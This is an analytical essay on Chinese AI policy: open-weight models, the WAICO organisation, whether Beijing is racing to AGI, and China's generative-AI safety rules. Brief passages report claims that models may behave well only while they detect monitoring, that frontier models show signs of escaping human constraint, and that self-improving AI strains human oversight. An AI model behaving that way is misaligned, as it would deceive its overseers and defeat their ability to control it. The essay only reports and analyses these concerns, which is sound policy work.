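The Center for American Progress notes that China has made open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, central to its international AI strategy, while the leading American laboratories mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers.

Open models fit AI Plus well. A hospital or a machine-tool factory can run a free model on its own computers, adapt it to its work and keep its data on site. Thousands of organisations can do this without waiting for a single supplier, which helps the government meet its adoption targets. The State Council has encouraged open-source work, even asking universities to consider it when they award course credit and assess staff.

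Open models also make sense for companies short of chips, because customers who download a model can run it on their own hardware instead of the developer's. Sun argued that giving the model away and competing on efficiency is a rational choice when compute is scarce, and that DeepSeek's decision to do so "happens to serve state goals".

Free Chinese models win goodwill abroad and get customers used to Chinese technology. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reported from Shanghai in July that Beijing has been using "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global governance. A government that fears losing access to American services can keep a downloaded model even if its relations with the United States or China worsen.

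The policy has drawbacks for China. A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, and cannot recall it later. The Five-Year Plan leaves companies free to keep their models closed, and Chorzempa said Alibaba might do so. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source work but insisted that AI must stay under human control. Some experts took this as a hint that Beijing could restrict open models if security problems appeared, according to the Center for American Progress.

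Chinese companies' practice of publishing their models also slightly weakens the China argument against slowing down AI. If a Chinese laboratory overtook its American rivals and published its model, those rivals could download it and build on it, so the lead would be hard to keep. But this holds only while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, and a company that has just taken the lead has more to lose by doing so than one that is trying to catch up.

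### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The same mixture of technology and diplomacy led to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026). Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among the countries that signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026).

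China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so, and the organisation was still preparing to start full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Its broad official purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's promises at the accompanying conference give a better idea of what poorer members can expect. They include 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to a Caixin Global summary (2026).

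The Five-Year Plan lists WAICO together with joint work on technical standards, regulatory frameworks and ethical guidelines. China can expect to benefit, because a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and adopts standards drafted in Shanghai is likely to buy Chinese equipment later and may side with China when governments argue about the rules. The Center for American Progress calls the organisation Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. Xi gave that reading some support when, according to a summary of his speech by China's State Council (2026), he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which fits China's usual complaint about export controls.

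WAICO is slightly at odds with earlier Chinese statements. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council supported the United Nations as the "primary channel" for governing AI, but WAICO is outside the UN system. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the ceremony and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

The organization is not yet a useful place to negotiate a slowdown. The United States is not a member, and the foreign ministry's account of the agreement does not mention limits on training or any means of verification.

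### Private laboratories, idle computers and a crackdown

Much of China's AI development began in private companies rather than with the state's plans. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek, the laboratory that did most to make Chinese models famous, in 2023 and paid for its early work. The large internet companies had started earlier. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, wrote that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion".

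The government seems to think that companies should have a larger role. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown's centre, explained in the forum that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in America, and that they often fail to get their discoveries to market. The new Five-Year Plan therefore gives leading companies more say over which technical routes to follow and how to spend state research money. Murphy found that the plan has many aspirations but few specifics. For example, it promises companies more access to scientific data from state projects but doesn't settle who decides which companies will get it.

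Local competition has produced considerable waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described in the forum how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. Many state bodies and state-owned companies also prefer to run their own machines. A state-backed think tank puts cloud computing use at about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. As a result, many small installations compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a big cloud company would.

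Estimates of China's total computing power therefore overstate what a frontier developer could use for one large training run, because they include chips in half-empty provincial data centres. A directed national effort would have concentrated those chips in a few places from the start. Beijing is now trying to do something similar by taking back control over where data centres are built and linking the existing ones, which suggests that it lacked that control before.

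The state still matters. Sun's description of its role seems the most accurate: the government arranges prices, contracts and loans so that the choice it prefers is usually the cheapest, rather than ordering companies to build particular models. This system is good at spreading technology and building an industry. It is less suited to a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project, although the government could change its methods if its leaders decided they needed one.

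The government has also shown that it can stop companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, even though the science ministry had chosen it in 2017 as one of the companies to lead national AI platforms. The campaign also reached ride-hailing, gaming and private tutoring companies before it eased in 2022.

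This episode is mixed evidence for the China argument. Beijing accepted heavy losses in an industry it needed, so it is hard to maintain that fear of falling behind would always stop Chinese leaders from restraining their own AI companies. But Beijing acted because of concerns about financial risk, monopoly, data and the political influence of rich founders, not to slow down a dangerous technology.

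Zhang sees a regular pattern in how Beijing regulates new industries. Officials let companies move ahead, often delay sweeping rules until a problem becomes highly visible, and then step in fast, sometimes so sharply that they frighten investors. The new Five-Year Plan endorses a version of this called "trigger-based regulation". If Chinese officials treat frontier AI the same way, they would probably slow it down after a serious accident, perhaps more abruptly than a Western government could. This approach depends on people still being able to control the first serious accident.

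## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, a claim that can describe at least three different aims. The China argument depends on a fairly specific one, because its first premise is that China is pursuing the same advanced AI as the West and will not stop of its own accord.

| Aim | What would show it | Likely effect of a Western pause |
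|---|---|---|
| Building AGI first | Top leaders set a date for AGI and concentrate chips, money and researchers in a few laboratories, probably with more secrecy | China carries on and gains ground |
| Keeping up with the US frontier | Developers judge their models against American ones, and officials treat a growing gap as a problem | China catches up, then has to decide whether to go further without a leader to follow |
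| Spreading AI through the economy fastest | Officials set adoption targets, subsidise users and open trial zones | Very little, since existing models are good enough for most uses |

China can have all of these aims at once, and different Chinese organisations can have different ones. Hardly anyone doubts that Chinese developers want to keep up. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary by Zhou (2026), compares the year's Chinese models with named American rivals and describes a narrowing gap. There is also little doubt that China wants AI to be widely adopted, since the State Council has set targets for this. The dispute is over whether China is also trying to build AGI first.

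### The case that Beijing mainly wants diffusion

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, used the phrase "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a paper on the AI race. In The Wire China (2025), he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI is between American companies. They drew on government plans, the Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform, Party journals and the views of Chinese policy advisers. They found that most of the influential advisers considered today's methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and they saw no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment in it.

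That last point is some evidence against a crash programme, which would need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide. Beijing also normally publicises its priorities because it wants provinces and companies to act on them. The point is weaker evidence against a small, secret programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were also writing six months before the new Five-Year Plan.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, wrote in *Does China care about AGI?* that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, but policymakers don't seem focused on a race to it. In a later Brookings essay, *China is running multiple AI races*, he wrote that the US is obsessed with AGI, while China competes over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical industry.

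Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard offer an economic explanation for China's preference for diffusion. Their central argument, as the interviewer summarises it in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, is that American talk of an "AI race" has obscured what the two countries are competing over. According to a summary of their paper by Harvard's D3 research institute, American companies use AI mainly to amplify office work because the United States has a service economy and plentiful private capital. China expects AI to matter most in the factories, robots and supply chains where it already has scale. If they are right, China's preference comes from the structure of its economy and should outlast any one plan.

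The government's targets and spending suggest that China is not racing to build AGI. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for AGI, and the state's AI fund is comparatively small. In August 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen, 2026), which listed what China would do in AI by 2030. The list included basic theory, chips, industry datasets, open-source software and green computing, but not AGI.

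### The case that China has AGI programmes

William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, have argued for years that Western observers overlook Chinese work on AGI because it doesn't look like ChatGPT. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human cognition, and said China's leaders hoped for a "first-mover advantage". *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used public sources to identify 30 Chinese institutions working on some aspect of general AI, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

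The Georgetown analysts' most concrete case is Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's leading state-funded institutes are pursuing AGI there by "embodying" AI, so that a system learns from acting in real surroundings and not only from text. In a presentation reported by The Washington Times (2025), the analysts said the pilot was meant to reach every part of the city's industry, commerce and human interaction, then spread through Hubei province and eventually the country. Hannas also collected Chinese government funding plans for 2024 and 2025, but it is still difficult to determine how much of the money goes to these other routes to AGI.

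This method identifies programmes well but gives little indication of their size. Thirty institutions could be a major national effort or thirty small research groups, and an institute that depends on state grants has a reason to make its work sound ambitious. The research shows that the Chinese state funds some work on AGI, which sceptics tend to underemphasise, but without spending figures the evidence falls well short of showing a race.

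The Wuhan project is also hard to describe as "the same advanced AI" in premise 1. It teaches machines through the city's factories and shops, so it would neither stop nor suddenly come much closer to success if American companies stopped training larger language models.

A 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim about national policy. It traces AGI in Chinese policy from a Politburo session on AI that Xi led in 2018, through local initiatives begun in Beijing and several provinces in 2020, to what it calls "AGI-linked targets" in AI Plus. On this reading, China pursues frontier breakthroughs and diffusion together, and each supports the other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) similarly describes a "dual-track approach". The general point is plausible, since a country can build frontier models and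 sell cheap ones at the same time. But calling the AI Plus targets AGI-linked is a stretch, because they measure only adoption.

### A problem of translation

Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Translators at CSET chose "general purpose AI" in one text, explaining that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition. Hannas, who also works at CSET, and Chang began with this term when an interviewer asked them about myths surrounding Chinese AGI.

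In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong* AI, which dealt largely with computing power, training data, large models and their uses. The measures look like an AGI policy if the term is translated as "AGI", but like ordinary support for the chatbot industry if it is translated as "general-purpose AI".

The 2026 Five-Year Plan, which calls for exploring "pathways" to AGI, is stronger evidence of China's interest. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that the planners used a separate phrase for general-purpose large models, so they probably meant AGI in the usual sense. Yet the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and "explore" is a cautious verb. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is coming and will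 change everything.

Outside government, "AGI" can mean even less. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles".

### What the laboratories say they want

Chinese companies are more direct about pursuing AGI. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding and has an internal framework for defining it, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more guarded about superintelligence in Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030* (2025), where he called the concept too vague to put a date on and said he expected any version that existed by 2030 to surpass people only in some respects.

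Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at the company's annual conference in 2025. He said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would advance from there to a superintelligence able to improve itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), by the newsletter writer afra, who attended, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The newsletter ChinaTalk republished the account as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, with an introduction suggesting that Wu was appealing to investors. Alibaba's share price had jumped on the growth of its cloud business and its renewed promise to invest in AI, and investors everywhere were rewarding companies that talked this way.

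Qian gathered many more statements from speeches, interviews and company publications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that the laboratory had bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. MiniMax's chief executive calls AGI inherently multimodal. ByteDance names world models, which predict how surroundings will respond to an action, as one of its paths to AGI. The evidence on Moonshot is thinner, because speaking at an event named after AGI doesn't commit a company to building it. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, gave a keynote at a January 2026 summit called AGI-Next, alongside researchers from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

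Some of this is marketing. Zhang described one of Zhipu's plans for AGI shortly before the company went public. Qian still thinks the claims have some substance, because founders, academics and scientists close to the state keep describing similar designs. But many AI governance researchers in China said that DeepSeek and perhaps Zhipu were the only laboratories pursuing AGI, and that the rest were trying to sell products.

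The common design is a loop in which a model perceives the world, predicts what its actions will do, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. The loop is slow because the robot has to act in the physical world. Qian suggests that it appeals to Chinese researchers partly because they are short of chips, while China has plenty of factories. American laboratories mostly expect a faster route called recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments that produce its successor, which then does the same job better.

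Qian found that Chinese laboratories were taking the slow route but also doing much of what American laboratories were doing, without calling it recursive self-improvement. If they were taking only the slow route, premise 1 would be doubtful. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training. The institute reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, and both had reason to want faster programming whether or not they believed in AGI.

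Chinese researchers now talk about self-improving AI too. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model team, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

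This is the best evidence for premise 1. By late 2026 several leading Chinese developers were openly pursuing the approach that American laboratories consider decisive, though that does not show how much progress they have made. Jacquesthibs thinks the companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which may affect how much danger they expect.

### What officials said in 2026

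Official and semi-official writing also changed during the year, but not towards calling for a race. In January the People's Daily ran *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation whose speakers included Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. In the July speech in which he insisted on human control, Xi also said that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool".

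On 5 November the Guangming Daily, another central newspaper, printed *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (Fan, 2026), an essay by Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry. Fan argues that society does need AGI, provided people can observe what it does, trace its actions and restrain it. He thinks that people chasing benchmark scores and people calling for a pause are both arguing about how capable AI should become, when they should first ask whether anyone can govern it. He also rejects building AGI first and adding guardrails later, because a model may behave well only while it detects monitoring. The essay shows that an official newspaper will print these views, but Fan wrote under his own name, so it is not a statement of government policy.

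*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some may read the passage as the journal's own view, jacquesthibs adds, and some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

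The article doesn't propose slowing down or trying to reach AGI first. But it weakens a reassuring argument that sceptics could make in 2025, that Beijing was not racing to AGI because its advisers didn't expect it soon. A journal that warns of an intelligence explosion is at least taking the possibility seriously.

### How China could reach AGI without a national race

Even if Beijing cares mostly about diffusion, it could still end up with AGI without ever deciding to build it. The government supports data centres, domestic chips and software agents to spread AI. Companies use these to train better models because customers pay for agents that finish more of their work. The agents also write code and run experiments, so each model helps to build the next one.

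Researchers also push for AGI. Qian found that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify work on AGI, and that their ideas reach China's top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi.

Even if the sceptics' evidence is all correct, it shows only that the Chinese government has not organised a race to build AGI. A Western pause might still be unsafe, because Chinese companies could carry on anyway, although with fewer chips and less money than their American rivals.

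The government's ambitions are equally hard to infer from the companies'. Zhipu's stated goal is some evidence of how hard it will work, but little evidence of whether Beijing would let it finish, given how abruptly regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale. What China does "of its own accord", in the words of premise 1, depends on the government at least as much as on the laboratories, and officials have said repeatedly that they want AI they can control.

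### Whether talk of a race can start one

A government that is not now racing to build AGI could start because it thinks its rival is racing. American officials say that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently, and they restrict chip sales and fund their own industry accordingly. Chinese leaders who had doubted the importance of AGI could see this, decide that the risk of being wrong is too great, and start their own programme. American officials could then point to that programme as proof that they were right.

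Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, a small group of people brought three ideas into American policy: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. These ideas led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from getting AGI first. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society warns in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a strategy based on such an incomplete picture could do far more harm than the threat it is meant to counter.

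The second half is less certain. In May 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a Washington panel why all this had not already destabilised relations. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were saying, he would find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable". AEI (2025) reported that the panel largely left the question unanswered. Its own explanation was that Chinese policymakers were far more concerned with near-term diffusion. Events since then mostly support this explanation. Beijing's main statement in the month after the White House published its AI Action Plan was AI Plus, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 added a phrase about AGI but no AGI programme.

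American talk alone had not visibly set off a Chinese race by the spring of 2026. It could have more effect now that Chinese officials take rapid self-improvement more seriously. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie found that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how China's leaders see their own technological and economic position. If that is right, a widening American lead might push Beijing towards a race even if American politicians stopped talking about one. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but feared that a country that joined late would be worse off for the delay and might act dangerously.

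It would be hard to prove that talk of a race caused any later change in China's strategy. Chinese leaders can see AI improving for themselves, and a programme that began in 2027 might be a response more to the models of 2026 than to anything an American official said. Warnings from people who want to slow down could also encourage China to race. When Amodei warns that AI may soon build its own successors, he is also telling Beijing that the technology is close and extremely powerful. He adds that the first country to build it may be unable to control it, and that is the warning *Qiushi* has repeated so far.

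## Whether Chinese AI regulation is light-touch

Premise 2 of the China argument, that the Chinese government places little restraint on its AI developers, is wrong if taken literally. A company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a requirement no other country had in early 2024, according to *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024). Yet Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who described how Beijing tends to regulate late and then abruptly, considers China's AI rules lenient. Both can be true, because a government can closely watch what a chatbot says and take little interest in how the company built it.

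### What a company must do before launching a chatbot

The main duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

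The measures give little detail on what counts as a safe chatbot. That detail is in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing of services, so a company that ignores it puts its application at risk.

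The checks begin with the training data. Before a company collects data from a website, a data vendor or an open dataset, it must examine a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it must sample again, with the same limit, and then filter all the remaining data using keywords, classification software or human reviewers. It needs people's consent to use their personal information. A company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard doesn't specify a proportion.

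The standard lists 31 risks that the company has to test for:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
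| Failures in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. The questions cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Human testers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and an automated test also uses at least 1,000. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

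That pass mark is fairly lenient. A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Because the rate pools all the risks, it can even pass while getting every question about one risk wrong. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, a draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that gets them all wrong lowers its score by only 2.5 percentage points. But the test applies to the model's raw output. Companies also screen what users type, and the standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

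A separate test measures refusals. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. With 300 questions, the model has to refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. (These refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix for reference. The 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on bad data are in the main text.)

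After launch, the provider must monitor for attacks, employ enough staff to watch over the service, handle complaints, and reassess the model after important updates. It must let users stop the company from training on what they type, and the standard suggests that the setting take no more than four clicks to reach. Users who repeatedly enter forbidden material face suspension.

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 435 applications under a simpler procedure for products that run on a model already on file. The Cyberspace Administration added 48 services and 46 applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information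 for generative AI services* (2026), and a further 72 services and 49 applications in the next two months. If none has been removed, the totals at the end of April were 868 services and 530 applications.

These figures show that clearance is routine, but not whether it is easy, because the regulator doesn't publish how many applicants gave up or how long the others waited. Chinese lawyers cited by Zhang found the assessment notably stricter than the usual one for online services and said it took considerable time.

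### How regulators softened the 2023 draft

The Cyberspace Administration published a first draft of the generative AI measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final text came out in July. Zhang compared the two article by article and found that regulators had relaxed many of the strictest duties:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
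| Accuracy of answers | The provider must ensure that content is true and accurate | The provider must take suitable measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | The provider must guarantee that data are true, accurate and objective | The provider must take suitable measures to improve quality |
| Illegal output | The provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | The provider must still act, but the three-month deadline is gone |
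| User data | No profiling of users | No general ban on profiling, but no unlawful storage or sharing of data that identify users |
| Misuse by users | The provider must suspend or end service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | The provider may choose a warning or a limit on functions, and only illegal acts count |
| Clearance before launch | For every public service | Only for services that could influence public opinion |

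Suppose a chatbot invents a damaging story about a bank. Under the draft, the provider would have broken its duty of accuracy as soon as the story appeared, and would have had three months to retrain the model. Under the final text, the provider can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Zhang describes this as a move from strict liability towards a negligence standard. The change matters a great deal for language models because no developer knows how to stop them completely from making things up.

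The most important change for the China argument is in who must follow the measures. The draft covered developing generative AI as well as using it to serve the public. The final version expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, a scholarly study of the measures, interprets the exemption the same way and adds that it covers business and industrial uses that don't serve the public directly.

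Zhang attributes the exemption partly to bureaucratic politics. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, and its main job is to control information, so it has limited interest in a model that the public can't use. Six other bodies co-signed the final text, including the planning, industry and science ministries, which all promote AI. The final text also cites China's law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not. Zhang infers that the agencies reached a compromise that favored the supporters of development. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the negotiations were private.

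Economic conditions also favored narrower rules. Youth unemployment was above 20% in June 2023, and investors were still nervous after the crackdown on technology companies. Applying the rules to every university laboratory and internal business tool would have added work for companies without doing much to control public speech.

The exemption leaves a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control. A Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size and use it to write code and design its successor without filing anything under the measures. It has to file only when it wants to offer the model to the public.

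Regulators did not soften the political requirements in the same way. Providers still have to uphold "core socialist values". Zhang cites a joke in Chinese technology circles that machines have to learn how not to speak as well as how to speak.

### The other rules, and the law that has not arrived

The generative AI measures built on two earlier sets of rules, both still in force. The first, described in an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI law by the law firm Han Kun, took effect in March 2022 and governs recommendation algorithms, including those used for news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping. Companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion and let users switch off personalised recommendations. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

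The rules on "deep synthesis", the artificial production of text, voices, images and video, followed in January 2023. They are mainly about deception and apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run services that use it.

Labelling has been compulsory across all these media since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible sign to AI-generated content where it could mislead people, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. A user can ask for a copy without the visible sign, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Regulators were enforcing the rules by February 2026, when they announced strict action against false content posted without AI labels, according to a bulletin by the law firm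 Merits & Tree.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and brought AI into a national law on network security for the first time. In one article, the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the article gives developers no specific test to pass. The amendments also raised the top fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which would be a small cost for Alibaba.

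The newest rules cover AI companions, which are services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect in July. An article on a University of Cologne blog calls them the world's first national rules specifically for such services, and says that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The rules address a harm that has little to do with politics, so they are some evidence against the view that Beijing regulates AI only to protect the Party.

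China still has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included one. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected China's separate AI rules to lead to a "capstone" national law. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.

Officials revived the idea of a comprehensive AI law in 2026. In July, *AI governance calls for effective legislation*, a China Daily article, said China intended to accelerate legislation. Caixin reported that the planning ministry again promised faster work on a "basic" and "comprehensive" law at a press conference on 3 November. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026),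 but none on AI.

The promised law's effect on frontier developers is unclear. It could extend supervision to training and internal use, which the 2023 measures don't cover, or it could mainly promote the industry. Local lawmakers seem to be choosing promotion. In July 2026, Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, and Xiamen were consulting on draft regulations to promote the AI industry, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin.

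### Zhang's case that the rules help the industry

Zhang argued in an October 2023 article, *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, that the new measures helped Chinese companies, while most foreign commentary that year treated them as a burden. She developed the argument in the longer paper. In her view, Beijing is strict about political content but lenient towards the industry in most other respects, and it uses regulation partly to signal official support for AI.

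Zhang argues that the Chinese government has a weak incentive to regulate AI strictly because it also plans the sector, invests in companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, particularly facial recognition. American chip controls weaken that incentive further, because officials don't want to add to the industry's difficulties. Job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy may be serious harms, but in her view they had not yet threatened political stability, which is what would make the leadership act.

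Zhang uses the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea of law's "expressive power" to explain the purpose of a law that protects people so little. A law can change behaviour by informing people of what the authorities want, even if nobody enforces it. When seven agencies sign a text telling officials to be tolerant towards AI, judges and local regulators learn that they should go easy on the industry, and investors learn that another crackdown is unlikely. The softened draft is her main evidence. She also points to the E-Commerce Law, whose 2017 draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them.

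The list of organisations that drafted the 2025 safety standard fits this account, since it includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which all have to meet the standard themselves. Zhang Linghan, one of the individual drafters, appears to be the legal scholar whom the paper quotes as saying that failing to develop AI is the biggest threat to China's national security. Companies help write technical standards in many countries, so their involvement doesn't prove that regulators gave in to them. However, it makes the standard unlikely to include requirements that the largest developers thought they could not meet.

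Critics reply that the rules impose real burdens. Zhang cites industry experts who warned that duties on content, data, intellectual property and ethics could hold back Chinese innovation. In the Carnegie paper, Matt Sheehan described the Chinese rules as some of the world's first binding national regulations on AI, and thought them worth studying for countries that want to compete or cooperate with China. A duty to obtain clearance before launch is also unusual for a lenient system. Zhang recognises this and calls the duty a licensing requirement.

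The softening of the draft is also limited evidence that Chinese regulation is light-touch. Governments often publish a demanding draft and then relax it, so the change shows which way Chinese regulators moved, but not whether the final rules are lenient by international standards. To address this, Zhang compares the rules with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered a wider range of harms. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so her comparison no longer describes the United States.

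Her paper is from 2024, and China has since added the safety standard, the labelling rules and the rules on AI companions. The claim that the law offers the public "little protective value" describes the 2023 measures better than it describes Chinese AI regulation now. Her argument about developing powerful models has held up better, because none of the later rules removed the research exemption.

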